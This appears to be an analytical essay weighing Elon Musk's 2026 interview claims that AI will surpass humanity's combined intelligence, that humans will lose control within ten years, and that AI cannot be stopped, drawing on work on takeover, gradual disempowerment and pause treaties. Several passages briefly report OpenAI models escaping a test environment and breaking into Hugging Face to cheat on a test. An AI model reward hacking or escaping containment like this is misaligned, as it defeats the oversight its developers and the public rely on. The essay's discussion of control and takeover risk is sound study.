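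Newer chips will need less power for the same amount of computing. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power roughly quadrupled, so it got about a third more computing from each watt every year. Five more years of gains at that rate would cut the requirement to about 1,200 gigawatts, still more than twice America's electricity use.

Nobody seems to be planning for this in practice. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that forecast from the International Energy Agency and says power grids, not chips, are now the bottleneck. The bottleneck supports Musk's diagnosis, but the forecast counts against his date. If power doubled and each watt did four times as much computing, total compute would grow eightfold, which is only three of the eight doublings.

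Musk's solution is to put the data centres in space. He told Patel that a solar panel there produces about five times as much power as on the ground and needs no batteries because the sun always shines. He predicted that orbit would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months (by early 2029), and probably within 30. He also said that within five years SpaceX would be launching more AI every year than the total then running on Earth.

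The plan depends on Starship, SpaceX's giant reusable rocket. Musk assumes that each ton of satellite can supply 100 kilowatts, so adding 100 gigawatts a year would require launching a million tons of satellites on about 10,000 flights, more than one an hour. Ma (2026) notes in *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* that SpaceX's record was 165 launches, set in 2025, and that Starship was still in development. But Google also plans to test AI chips on solar-powered satellites, and Ma quotes Deutsche Bank's view that the obstacles have more to do with engineering than physics.

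Patel doubted the economics of orbital data centres. Energy makes up only 10 to 15% of what a data centre costs over its life, he said, and nobody can easily repair a chip in orbit. Musk answered that the problem was getting electricity at all. He said manufacturers had sold out of gas turbines through 2030, because only three companies cast the blades and vanes, and a utility could take a year to study a new connection. As for repairs, he would run the chips on the ground first to weed out early failures.

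Patel then asked why Musk didn't cover part of Nevada with solar panels. Musk blamed permits, and elsewhere in the interview he blamed tariffs of several hundred per cent on imported panels. This is the weakest part of his case, because a government can change permits and tariffs much faster than anyone can raise the launch rate sixtyfold. He had also told Diamandis that America could double the electricity it delivers each year without building any power plants, by charging batteries at night and using them during the day. If he is right, about 500 more gigawatts are available on the ground.

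Even if the power problem were solved, the supply of chips would still be a constraint. Musk says a new factory takes about five years to reach volume production, so one started in July 2026 would reach it around the time his forecast falls due. Tesla plans to build its own factory, but in February Musk admitted, "I don't know how to build a fab yet. I'll figure it out." He was more worried about memory chips than about processors. He hoped to launch 100 gigawatts of satellite capacity a year by 2029 or 2030 and a few hundred by early 2031. His schedules usually slip, but even if he keeps to this one, the satellites would probably supply less than a terawatt by mid-2031.

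### China

China has the opposite problem, with plenty of electricity and too few chips. Musk said it already generates more power than America, Europe and India combined. But it cannot easily make advanced chips, because ASML, a Dutch company, is not allowed to sell it the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Musk told Minton Beddoes that China was "closer than most people realize" to making its own. In February he had expected it to produce "pretty compelling chips in three or four years".

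Chinese companies have far less AI compute than American ones for now. They had the equivalent of about 1.16 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to New York Times figures cited in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. By these estimates, they had less compute combined than OpenAI. Their stock slightly more than doubled each year, while the world's stock, according to Epoch AI, tripled in 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

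Musk reasoned that if Chinese developers do this well with so little compute, they would have a good chance of leading with more. That may be true, but following a leader usually takes less compute than leading, so their efficiency might not last at the front. Musk did not mention to Minton Beddoes that if China solves its chip problem, AI compute can keep growing on Chinese electricity, and his five-year forecast then depends less on rockets.

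### AI's record by December 2026

AI has advanced quickly since July, and the task reading looks more plausible than it did. AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including some that specialists had failed to solve for generations. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model found the weaknesses by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, scoring above the earlier trend.

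These results fit the path Musk described for software, from better than most professionals towards better than all of them. But on the task reading, the claim is that people will do nothing better than AI, so a single ordinary exception would make it false, and in December 2026 there are many. Musk agreed when Minton Beddoes said that humanoid robots could not yet do assembly work. Most adults can learn to drive, yet most Teslas still need a human supervisor.

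Reliability is another weakness. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did it to cheat on a test, a larger-scale case of the reward hacking Patel had described. The attack took great skill, but the models failed to do the job. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools, for tasks including reading the literature, writing and coding. Much of this use assists human researchers.

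Mathematics also offers the best evidence for the collective reading. If a problem has been open for a century, the whole profession has failed to solve it, so an AI that solves it has in one sense beaten all mathematicians combined. However, the AI has the help of everything those mathematicians published, and a proof needs no laboratory. Musk told Patel that an AI claiming to have found new physics would have to propose an experiment to confirm it. A person or robot then has to carry out the experiment, and faster thinking does not speed up cell growth or metal fatigue. AI could therefore surpass humanity's combined efforts in mathematics years before it does so in medicine.

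### Other forecasts that stood in July 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He defined powerful AI as a model cleverer than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, and called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His date is earlier than Musk's and his definition is more exact, but it sets a lower bar than exceeding the intelligence of all humanity.

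The scenario *AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes AI surpassing people at almost everything by the end of 2027. By July 2026 the forecasters had moved their expected dates later, but their hardware numbers have held up well. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25 times a year and reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Epoch's figure of 16 million would grow to 100 million by then at 2.5 times a year. If growth stayed at 2.25 times a year, AI compute would match the central estimate for all human brains in late 2032.

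Researchers as a group were much more cautious. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is close to Musk's claim when read as being about tasks, and the 50% date is 16 years after his. But the researchers answered in late 2023, and the same survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060, so the figure was probably out of date by the time Musk spoke.

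The survey's dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. The two dates should be close, because an AI that can do every task can also do every occupation. Musk's phrase "sum of human intelligence" is vaguer than either survey question.

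## The claim that humans will not be in charge in ten years

The subject of control came up when Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether his companies would sell humanoid robots, or keep them and sell what the robots made. According to the transcript of The Economist's full video, he replied that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think he would be controlling an AI vastly smarter than himself. She then asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years.

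When Musk said "I think it is unlikely", he meant that humans were unlikely to stay in charge, as his next words show. Given a large enough gap in intelligence, he said, "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge", comparing humans to the chimpanzees.

Musk described the gap between AI and humans as vastly greater than the gap "between AI and chimpanzees". He must have meant the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because an AI cleverer than people would be even further ahead of chimpanzees. The transcript of the clip, *Elon Musk on AI*, has the same words, so the slip is almost certainly his rather than a transcription error.

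Minton Beddoes introduced the ten-year timeframe by asking Musk at the start of the interview to describe 2036. But near the end, Musk himself said that AI and robots would "really dominate everything" in less than ten years.

In February, Musk told Patel that he found it difficult to imagine humans in charge of AI if they had, say, 1% of all intelligence. This roughly agrees with his ten-year prediction, assuming AI matches humanity's total intelligence in mid-2031 and AI compute keeps doubling every seven to nine months, as Epoch AI's figures suggest. AI would then need log₂(99), or about 6.6, more doublings to reach 99 times the human total, which it would complete between mid-2035 and mid-2036. Musk did not make this calculation, and it treats intelligence as an amount of computation, which is problematic. He also spoke to Patel of a million times more silicon intelligence than biological,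 which AI would reach between 2043 and 2046 at the same pace.

### Control by whom, and over what

Musk did not say what being in charge means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. Humanity has never controlled the world as a single agent. Particular people and governments control parts of it, often against each other's wishes. Musk's claim could therefore mean that governments will no longer be able to restrain AI, or that ordinary people will no longer run their own lives, and the first could happen without the second.

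*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a more practical test. If safety depends on people stepping in, they need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop it. People can lose all three and still have formal authority. A manager may approve decisions she cannot evaluate, and a hospital may keep the right to switch off a system it can no longer run without. By this test, Musk could be right even if humans still hold every office and sign every document in 2036, which will make his claim hard to judge.

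### Does the cleverer side always rule?

Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. AI will become far more intelligent than people.
2. Less intelligent beings do not rule much more intelligent ones.
3. So people will not rule AI.

The evidence for rapid gains in AI's intelligence is the same as for the five-year forecast. But that forecast was about total intelligence, while the argument about control depends on individual AIs being more capable than individual humans, as humans are more capable than the chimpanzees that lost out to them. By common estimates, there are about 20 quadrillion ants with about 250,000 neurons each. Together they have roughly seven times as many neurons as humanity, but they are not in charge. If Musk's forecast came true only in the sense that chips did more processing than brains, that would not establish who was in charge.

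The claim that the less intelligent do not rule has a respectable history. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls it the gorilla problem. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he observes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have only as much of a future as humans allow them. But Russell sees this as a problem for engineers to solve, and much of his book is about building machines that defer to what people want. Musk treats it as a forecast, though he once also treated it as a warning. In 2018 he told Axios that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the rest "into a very small habitat".

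Musk's single example from evolution does not explain how the more intelligent side wins. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind people's opinions on AI risk, found four speakers who made much the same argument but included an explanation. They argued that a vastly more intelligent entity can predict less intelligent ones and so exploit them, while they can neither control it nor negotiate with it. This is plausible in chess, where computers already beat people, but less obvious when the less intelligent side owns the power stations that AI depends on.

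Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have made the best-known recent case for the same conclusion. According to Hiscott's *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Unlike Musk, they expect the AI to then use up the Earth's resources and kill everyone. A review on the website Lawfare objects that they have not settled whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The same objection applies to Musk, who did not explain to Minton Beddoes how AI would come to be in charge.

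Musk himself supplied a good counterexample. When Patel pointed out that brilliant scientists worked for the Nazis and the Soviets, Musk replied that someone stuck in a system he cannot escape will "do physics within that system". He cited Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer. His story that von Braun was on death row is exaggerated, as the Gestapo held him for about two weeks in 1944. Von Braun was presumably cleverer than most of the officials he answered to, and they still decided what his rockets were for. The gap Musk has in mind is far larger than the differences between people, and a much cleverer prisoner might find a way out. Even so, the example shows that the more intelligent side can end up serving the less intelligent one, and that the outcome depends on what the less intelligent side controls.

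Institutions are another possible exception. At Harvard in November 2025, the economist Glen Weyl argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems, according to Harvard's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). If he is right, people already live with systems more capable than any individual, such as large companies and states, and sometimes restrain them. But those institutions depend on human staff, who can strike, leak information or refuse orders.

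### Intelligence, power and who builds the machines

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise of the comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that intelligence is only one source of it. Human brains have changed little since prehistoric times, but knowledge and tools let a modern society alter the climate, which a prehistoric band could not do. They see AI as another tool, so they think it should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

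For most of the time that humans have existed, they were much cleverer than chimpanzees but did not threaten them as a species, which seriously weakens the chimpanzee argument. Humans became dominant through farming, guns and chainsaws, which took a very long time to accumulate. But an AI can use everything humans have already invented, and someone might give it those tools on its first day.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on AI remaining a tool. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, disputes this and says their argument jumps from the gradual spread of AI's effects to the conclusion that AI is like earlier technologies. Unlike a hammer, an AI agent pursues a goal even when nobody is directing it. The OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July were working towards a goal in a way their developers had not intended. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim to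 a world in which AI is far more advanced than today, and say they do not know what comes after that.

A simpler difference between the two cases is that people design AI, train it, own what it runs on and decide when to release it, whereas chimpanzees had no such control over humans. People could also give a system narrow permissions, monitor it automatically and rehearse what to do when it misbehaves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that such measures can preserve control without a human approving every action. Evolution also made humans and chimpanzees compete for land and food, but a machine need not seek either. Twelve of the speakers in *Why They Disagree* gave some form of the usual reply, that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and keep itself running.

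Humans' advantage as the designers of AI also shrinks as AI does more of the designing. Der Spiegel (2026) reported in the summer that people still decided which part of the code an AI should improve. AI was writing more than 80% of the code at Anthropic, but developers had to check it line by line. This gives humans a lot of control, of a kind chimpanzees never had over humans, but the checking is laborious and every developer has a commercial reason to do less of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that systems that can build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

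Musk also assumes, with little discussion, that nobody can stop AI. If he is right about the link between intelligence and power, people could not control a vastly more intelligent AI once it existed, but they may still decide whether anyone builds it. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives Musk a lot of credit for admitting that humans would not stay in control, but complains that he plans to build such an AI anyway. Mowshowitz also quotes Rob Bensinger, who objects that people still "have levers we can pull" and could call for an international ban.

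### Losing control without a contest

Humans might also lose control without an AI outwitting them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. About 60% of America's GDP goes to labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and most consumers earn their money by working. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it were funded by taxes on AI profits instead, it would have less reason to care what they thought. Strikes would lose their force, as would boycotts by people with little to spend.

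Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI. A company that insists on human oversight will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, so managers who prefer to keep people involved will lose business to those who don't. As AI-run companies grow richer, they can spend more on persuading politicians and the public to let them continue.

This argument requires only that AI be somewhat better and cheaper than people at nearly every job. The AI would not have to want power. This makes it a better argument for Musk's claim than the chimpanzee comparison, although he did not use it.

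It also closely fits his picture of 2036. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, where they stay prosperous, perhaps through redistribution, but no longer decide where the economy is going. Musk expects machines to do the work and governments to send everyone cheques. That is close to relative disempowerment, and because incomes would be rising, many people might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

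Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would be so passive. He complains that in such scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and every feedback loop makes matters worse. He argues that people who expect to lose out organise, and that the expectation of powerful AI could set off serious conflict before it arrives. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

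Kulveit and colleagues answer that the loss of economic power would also weaken resistance in politics and culture. But that answer is weakest early on, while most adults still have jobs that matter and votes that politicians need. Musk's ten years would have to cover that early period and everything after it. So although gradual disempowerment is a good reason to think humans could lose control, it gives much less support to the claim that they will by 2036.

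### Whether curiosity implies care

Musk was cheerful about all this because he expects AI to treat people well. He told Minton Beddoes that AI would probably have good values, care about humanity and want people to be happy, and that developers should try to make sure it did. He thought the most important thing for safety was for AI to be "maximally truth-seeking" and curious, and that such an AI would "foster humanity". He did not explain why, but he has been making the argument since he launched xAI in 2023.

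*Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, a 2023 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the early version of Musk's argument. Musk argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into a machine because someone would then have to choose whose morality to use. Alexander liked that motive but explained why he thought the plan would fail.

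Musk gave Patel a longer version of this argument. He said an AI must exist and be curious to understand the universe, so it would want intelligence to spread and last, and would want to know what becomes of humanity. He said truth matters because nobody can discover new physics while deluded, and because an AI that has to lie may "go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith but keep them from knowing about it, so it concluded that it should bring them there dead.

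Patel asked why a curious AI wouldn't find its robots more interesting than people. Musk's reply is his best argument for his theory. He said that wiping out humanity would free up only enough material for a minuscule increase in the number of identical robots, and the AI would forever lose the chance to see how humanity might develop. An AI with the resources of the solar system would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone.

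Alexander had answered much of this three years earlier. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He argued that a curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and keep half the population miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to work out the principles, then run simulations instead. It might also lose interest. Researchers have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen and then, once they knew, gone back to drowning rats in jars to see how long they struggled.

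Musk's point about lost information does not answer these objections, because an AI could keep the information and get rid of the people. Mowshowitz adds that Musk compares humanity only with dull alternatives. An AI that found identical robots boring could make them all different. Patel made a similar point when he told Musk that humans are "not as interesting as the thing it could turn us into".

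Truth-seeking has the same weakness as curiosity. Patel brought up the Nazi and Soviet physicists to show that someone can be scrupulous about physics and still serve a monstrous government. An AI could likewise have no false beliefs about people and not care about them at all, just as a good con artist understands his victims very well and still cheats them.

When Patel pointed out that humans try to understand the universe without expanding the range of chimpanzees, Musk said that people had set up protected zones for them and chosen not to exterminate them. That is true, but chimpanzees are still endangered, and few people would call life on a reserve an age of amazing abundance. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) also takes human treatment of animals as a model, and its examples include pets, farms and scientific experiments. It proposes testing how an AI treats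 agents less capable than itself, which would at least check directly whether it cares for them.

It is also unclear whether anyone can make an AI curious or truthful in the required sense. Developers reward behaviour, and Alexander notes that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that sends probes to Neptune may love discovery, or it may want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, in which case an empty solar system would suit it best. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses Grok as an example. xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated", and the MechaHitler posts followed. Musk admitted that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a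 superintelligence that valued truth above everything would be lethal, because happy, free humans are an inefficient way of producing truths.

Grok's failure in 2025 does not prove that later models will fail. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an essay from November 2025, argues from experience with language models that AIs are turning out "really nice and somewhat naive", even as developers train them harder. If so, Musk's optimism may be justified, but largely for reasons other than his theory. If developers can make an AI care about people, they can do so directly, without relying on curiosity to produce that care. If they can't, it is hard to see why they would have more success making it curious.

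Musk conceded to Patel that "these things are only probabilities", and called his goal the best he could think of. His idea of a good result is also unusually broad. He said that a future with intelligence in it, "ideally" including human intelligence, would be good, though he added that he was very pro-human and wanted people to be "along for the ride". He used to argue against this view. When Larry Page once told him that different kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win, Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed, according to a New York Times report that Yudkowsky and Soares quote in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*

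### The Culture novels

Musk recommended the Culture novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks as an example of what a good future under AI might look like, and called them the best vision of an AI future he had read. The Culture is an enormously wealthy civilisation spread across the galaxy. Its people do not need to work and can do more or less as they please, while artificial intelligences called Minds run the spaceships and habitats they live in.

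Minton Beddoes had started reading the books because of Musk and was partway through *Excession*. She told him she did not find that future very appealing, because she did not think humans had agency in it. "They have agency," Musk said. When she answered that it was minimal compared with that of the Minds, he replied that they had it "in their small way".

They were talking about different levels of control. A citizen of the Culture has more freedom over his own life than anyone alive today, and the population can vote on major questions such as whether to go to war. But the Minds understand far more than the voters and carry out whatever the voters decide. *Excession* weakens Musk's side of the argument, since much of its plot concerns a group of Minds who secretly manoeuvre the Culture into a war. Mowshowitz goes further than Minton Beddoes and calls the Culture fairly dystopian. He points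 out that its people usually choose to die eventually and that, with rare exceptions, their lives make no difference to anything.

The novels illustrate what Musk hopes for but don't make it more likely. Banks made most of his Minds benevolent because he wanted to write about a society that had them, and he didn't have to build that society.

### What becomes of the companies

Musk expects to lose control along with everyone else. While explaining how much of his fortune would go in tax, he told Minton Beddoes that the only thing wealth gave him was control over the direction of his companies until AI was "so smart that it's in charge". At that point, he said, "controlling companies won't really matter".

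Neither of them discussed how this would happen. Shares and votes are legal rights, and an AI would not acquire them just by being intelligent. More probably, the owners would keep their titles while the AI made decisions they could no longer understand or risk overruling.

In the meantime Musk's control matters a great deal. He justified his control of SpaceX by the need to plan five to ten years ahead, and by his own forecast developers will settle the values of the AI that takes over during those same years. He told Patel he would remind Grok who its "daddy" was and instruct it to expand human consciousness. In 2023 Alexander appreciated that Musk did not want to be a dictator, but pointed out that by choosing the AI's goal, Musk would still be deciding for everyone, and irreversibly. The owner of an AI that follows orders can tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people, but an AI whose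 only goal is to satisfy its curiosity has no reason to obey.

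## The claim that AI cannot be stopped

Musk told Minton Beddoes that it was impossible to stop building AI, and then that stopping would probably be a mistake anyway, though it is the obvious response if humans are about to lose control of AI. In the transcript of The Economist's full video, he makes three different claims in little more than a minute.

Musk said of AI, "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." More broadly, he could not see "any way to really stop this incredible momentum". He then said he sometimes thought that people with a stop button "probably shouldn't press it", because he considered abundance for all the most likely result.

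In December 2025, Musk told the podcaster Katie Miller that he would certainly slow AI down if he could, according to The Singju Post's transcript. By July 2026 he was no longer sure he wanted to slow it down, though he was just as sure that he couldn't.

Minton Beddoes suggested that Musk had decided AI was inevitable and was going along for the ride. "Yes, pretty much," he said. "Let's enjoy the ride, is my philosophy at this point." Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) puts "AI is inevitable" in quotation marks in its headline, but Musk's word was "inexorable", and it was Minton Beddoes who said "inevitable". Musk made the remark about enjoying the ride the day before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, as The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) points out. But later in the interview he said he could go from "exhilaration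 to terror" about AI within a single day.

### The 10 to 20% risk and the rocket

Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he still saw a 10 to 20% chance that killer robots would end humanity. He had used that range since at least October 2024. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he was raising billions for xAI at the time.

"Well, in the long run, we're all dead, of course," Musk replied. He said the universe would probably end as a thin grey soup. Physicists call this heat death, the state in which energy has spread out so evenly that nothing more can happen. In that case, he said, "it really is all about the journey, because the destination is terrible".

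Minton Beddoes objected that ten years is not very far away. The heat death of the universe is no more a reason to accept killer robots than to stop wearing a seat belt. And if only the journey matters, it matters a great deal whether it ends in 2036. The line about the long run comes from John Maynard Keynes, who was complaining in 1923 that other economists neglected the near future.

Musk had already said the risk was "not zero", and he neither repeated nor withdrew the figure. According to CEOInterviews.AI's summary of *Elon Musk on AI*, he maintained the figure, but the transcript below the summary contains no such statement.

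She then asked whether he would get into one of his own rockets if he thought it had a 10 to 20% chance of exploding and killing him. In Cockatoo's transcript he answers, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it", and adds that all anyone can do is try to make the bad outcome less likely. In futurexlab's Japanese version, he says outright that he would board. Wallstreetcn's Chinese report, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), goes further in its headline, where he climbs in to enjoy the trip.

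The "but" makes this doubtful. Musk was probably changing the question to what a passenger should do once on board and unable to get off. That passenger may as well look out of the window, but this doesn't help anyone decide whether to board. Musk was more cautious about a rocket he might really fly in, saying in 2022 that he was not yet ready to go to Mars and citing his young son and "some nontrivial chance of dying" (Fortune, 2022).

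Even a sincere yes would cover only the risk to Musk's own life. American rocket regulation already makes this distinction. It lets space tourists sign away many safety protections, but the Federal Aviation Administration's launch rules have long limited the risk to any one member of the public to about one in a million per launch. The low end of Musk's range is 100,000 times higher, and it applies to 8.3 billion people, most of whom have had no say.

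### Whether anyone should press the button

Musk's reason for not pressing the button was that abundance is the most likely outcome, but he failed to weigh how bad the unlikely outcome would be. The most likely outcome of Russian roulette is also that nothing happens, yet with one bullet in six chambers the chance of death is 17%, which is within the range he used to give for the risk from AI.

A better argument for his view is that delaying AI would also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die every year, and an AI that could cure most diseases would save many of them. By a crude calculation, which is not Musk's, a 10% chance of killing 8.3 billion people is equivalent to 830 million expected deaths, or about 14 years of deaths at the present rate. A pause that removed all of that risk would therefore justify waiting up to 14 years, even if AI would otherwise have ended death at once.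 A pause that removed only one percentage point would justify waiting less than a year and a half. Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how much safer it would make AI. Musk and Minton Beddoes did not discuss this, or the option of a temporary stop, which would postpone the abundance without giving it up.

Musk's own long-term aim is a reason to wait. He told Minton Beddoes that he wanted the "future light cone of consciousness" to be as big as possible, meaning that conscious life should spread through as much of reachable space and time as it can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that anyone with such an aim should care far more about avoiding extinction than about speed, since a delay of even millions of years would lose only a tiny part of that future. The exception is a future in which the machines are conscious, because they could fill the light cone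 without people and still meet the aim as Musk put it.

### "Join the club"

Musk supported his claim to be powerless by describing how he created OpenAI, from which Anthropic later split. By his account, he had not meant to speed AI up but had done so twice. He concluded that every path led to acceleration, and that one could either "be sad about it or join the club", words that GMX's *Elon Musk urges public to 'enjoy the ride' with AI* also quotes.

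Musk's story undercuts his claim that AI cannot be stopped. If OpenAI and Anthropic made AI arrive sooner, then its pace depends on what people decide to do. Musk had also tried very few ways to slow it down. He founded a rival to the leading company, which is an odd way to slow a race, and the only other attempt he discussed was the 2023 letter.

Musk is right that he couldn't stop AI alone. If he closed his AI business and stopped renting computing power to Anthropic as soon as the contract let him, he might slow two of the leading developers for a while, but Google, OpenAI and the Chinese companies would carry on. But the same is true of almost any collective problem. Governments largely ended acid rain, which no single factory owner could have done.

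### The case that nobody can stop it

There is a good argument that governments are just as helpless, though Musk did not set it out in full. A company that pauses loses customers and staff to rivals, so only a rule that binds them all can hold them back. A country that imposes such a rule faces the same problem with rival countries. Musk raised this when Minton Beddoes asked about banning Kimi K3. He said Washington could forbid American companies to use Chinese models but had no authority over China or the rest of the world.

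*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what happens when the leading country stops alone. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which closes roughly a tenth of the remaining gap each month. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind, and 81% of its progress at first comes from learning from the leader. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it takes 12 months to catch up rather than the six that the initial gap suggests.

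Models also spread. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The best open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model was released, nobody could recall it. Even if its developer kept it private and later deleted it, other countries could not be sure that no copy survived.

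Barnett also cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years at the slowest of those rates, or fewer than 30 in two years at the fastest. Inspectors can find a building that holds 100,000 chips, but they would struggle to find 30.

Finally, much of the technology for policing a ban is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on chips that meter their own use and on cryptographic proof that a developer followed the rules while training a model. Neither works well enough yet to support a treaty.

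### The case that governments can

The strongest evidence against Musk's claim is his own statement to Minton Beddoes that Chinese AI companies were short of chips because the United States had banned the export of the newest ones. So a government had already slowed AI development in a rival country without that country's consent. Musk expected China to get round the ban by making its own chips, in which case the ban would only delay AI development there. Even so, "inexorable" is too strong a word for progress that an export ban can delay.

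The ban works because so few companies can make the hardware. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, Barnett writes, and they depend on a few suppliers for memory and lithography machines. Most of the chips already sold are in a fairly small number of large data centres. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, but people on the other side of the argument also accept these facts.

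He outlines how a halt could work. Governments would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips as they left the factory. They would also restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training, which would otherwise defeat the limit. Each country would let others check that it was complying. People could keep using today's models. If nobody trusted the monitoring equipment, countries could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would be expensive but require no new invention.

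Research is the hardest part to restrict because ideas are easier to hide than buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that two facts help inspectors: researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can push the frontier forward. It also predicts that AI will take over much of this research, which would leave a country with fewer human experts to track.

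Barnett thinks governments can still restrain AI but could lose that ability, perhaps without noticing. On his account, Musk's claim was false in July 2026 but could become true if enough people act as though it already were.

Rival powers have restrained technologies before. Gan's examples include American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, and the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Neither closely resembles a pause in AI, which would mean giving up something that both sides expect to be enormously profitable. Industry had substitutes for the chemicals, and the superpowers already had plenty of the weapons they limited. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the danger of a treaty without inspections, because the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after signing it.

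Gan's model suggests how long an agreement between two countries to pause AI development could last. Both gain from a pause because the risk of catastrophe falls and neither loses ground to the other. But each is tempted to cheat, so each must pay for enough monitoring to catch the other in time to respond. The number of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated later could make the same progress in less time. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later.

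In the main example, this makes the agreement worth keeping for about 19 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends that to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start. Gan warns that these numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate real countries' abilities. They also leave out the military secrets a country might expose by letting inspectors in. Still, the model suggests that a pause of a year or two is possible, but that the five-year pause some forecasters have proposed would need better terms. Stopping chip production as well should lengthen the time limit, since growth in compute causes it.

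*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is far more ambitious. It allows for a halt lasting decades and requires global enforcement on the grounds that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys the tools for enforcing such agreements, including chip tracking and on-site inspections, but covers only their technical feasibility and sets aside the legal and commercial obstacles.

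The greatest doubt about stopping AI is political. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours a halt, concedes that readers may reject its assumption that enough countries would agree to one. In July 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing was proposing a halt. Musk could easily have defended the claim that governments probably wouldn't stop AI, but he said he could see no way to do it, which is a different claim and much harder to defend.

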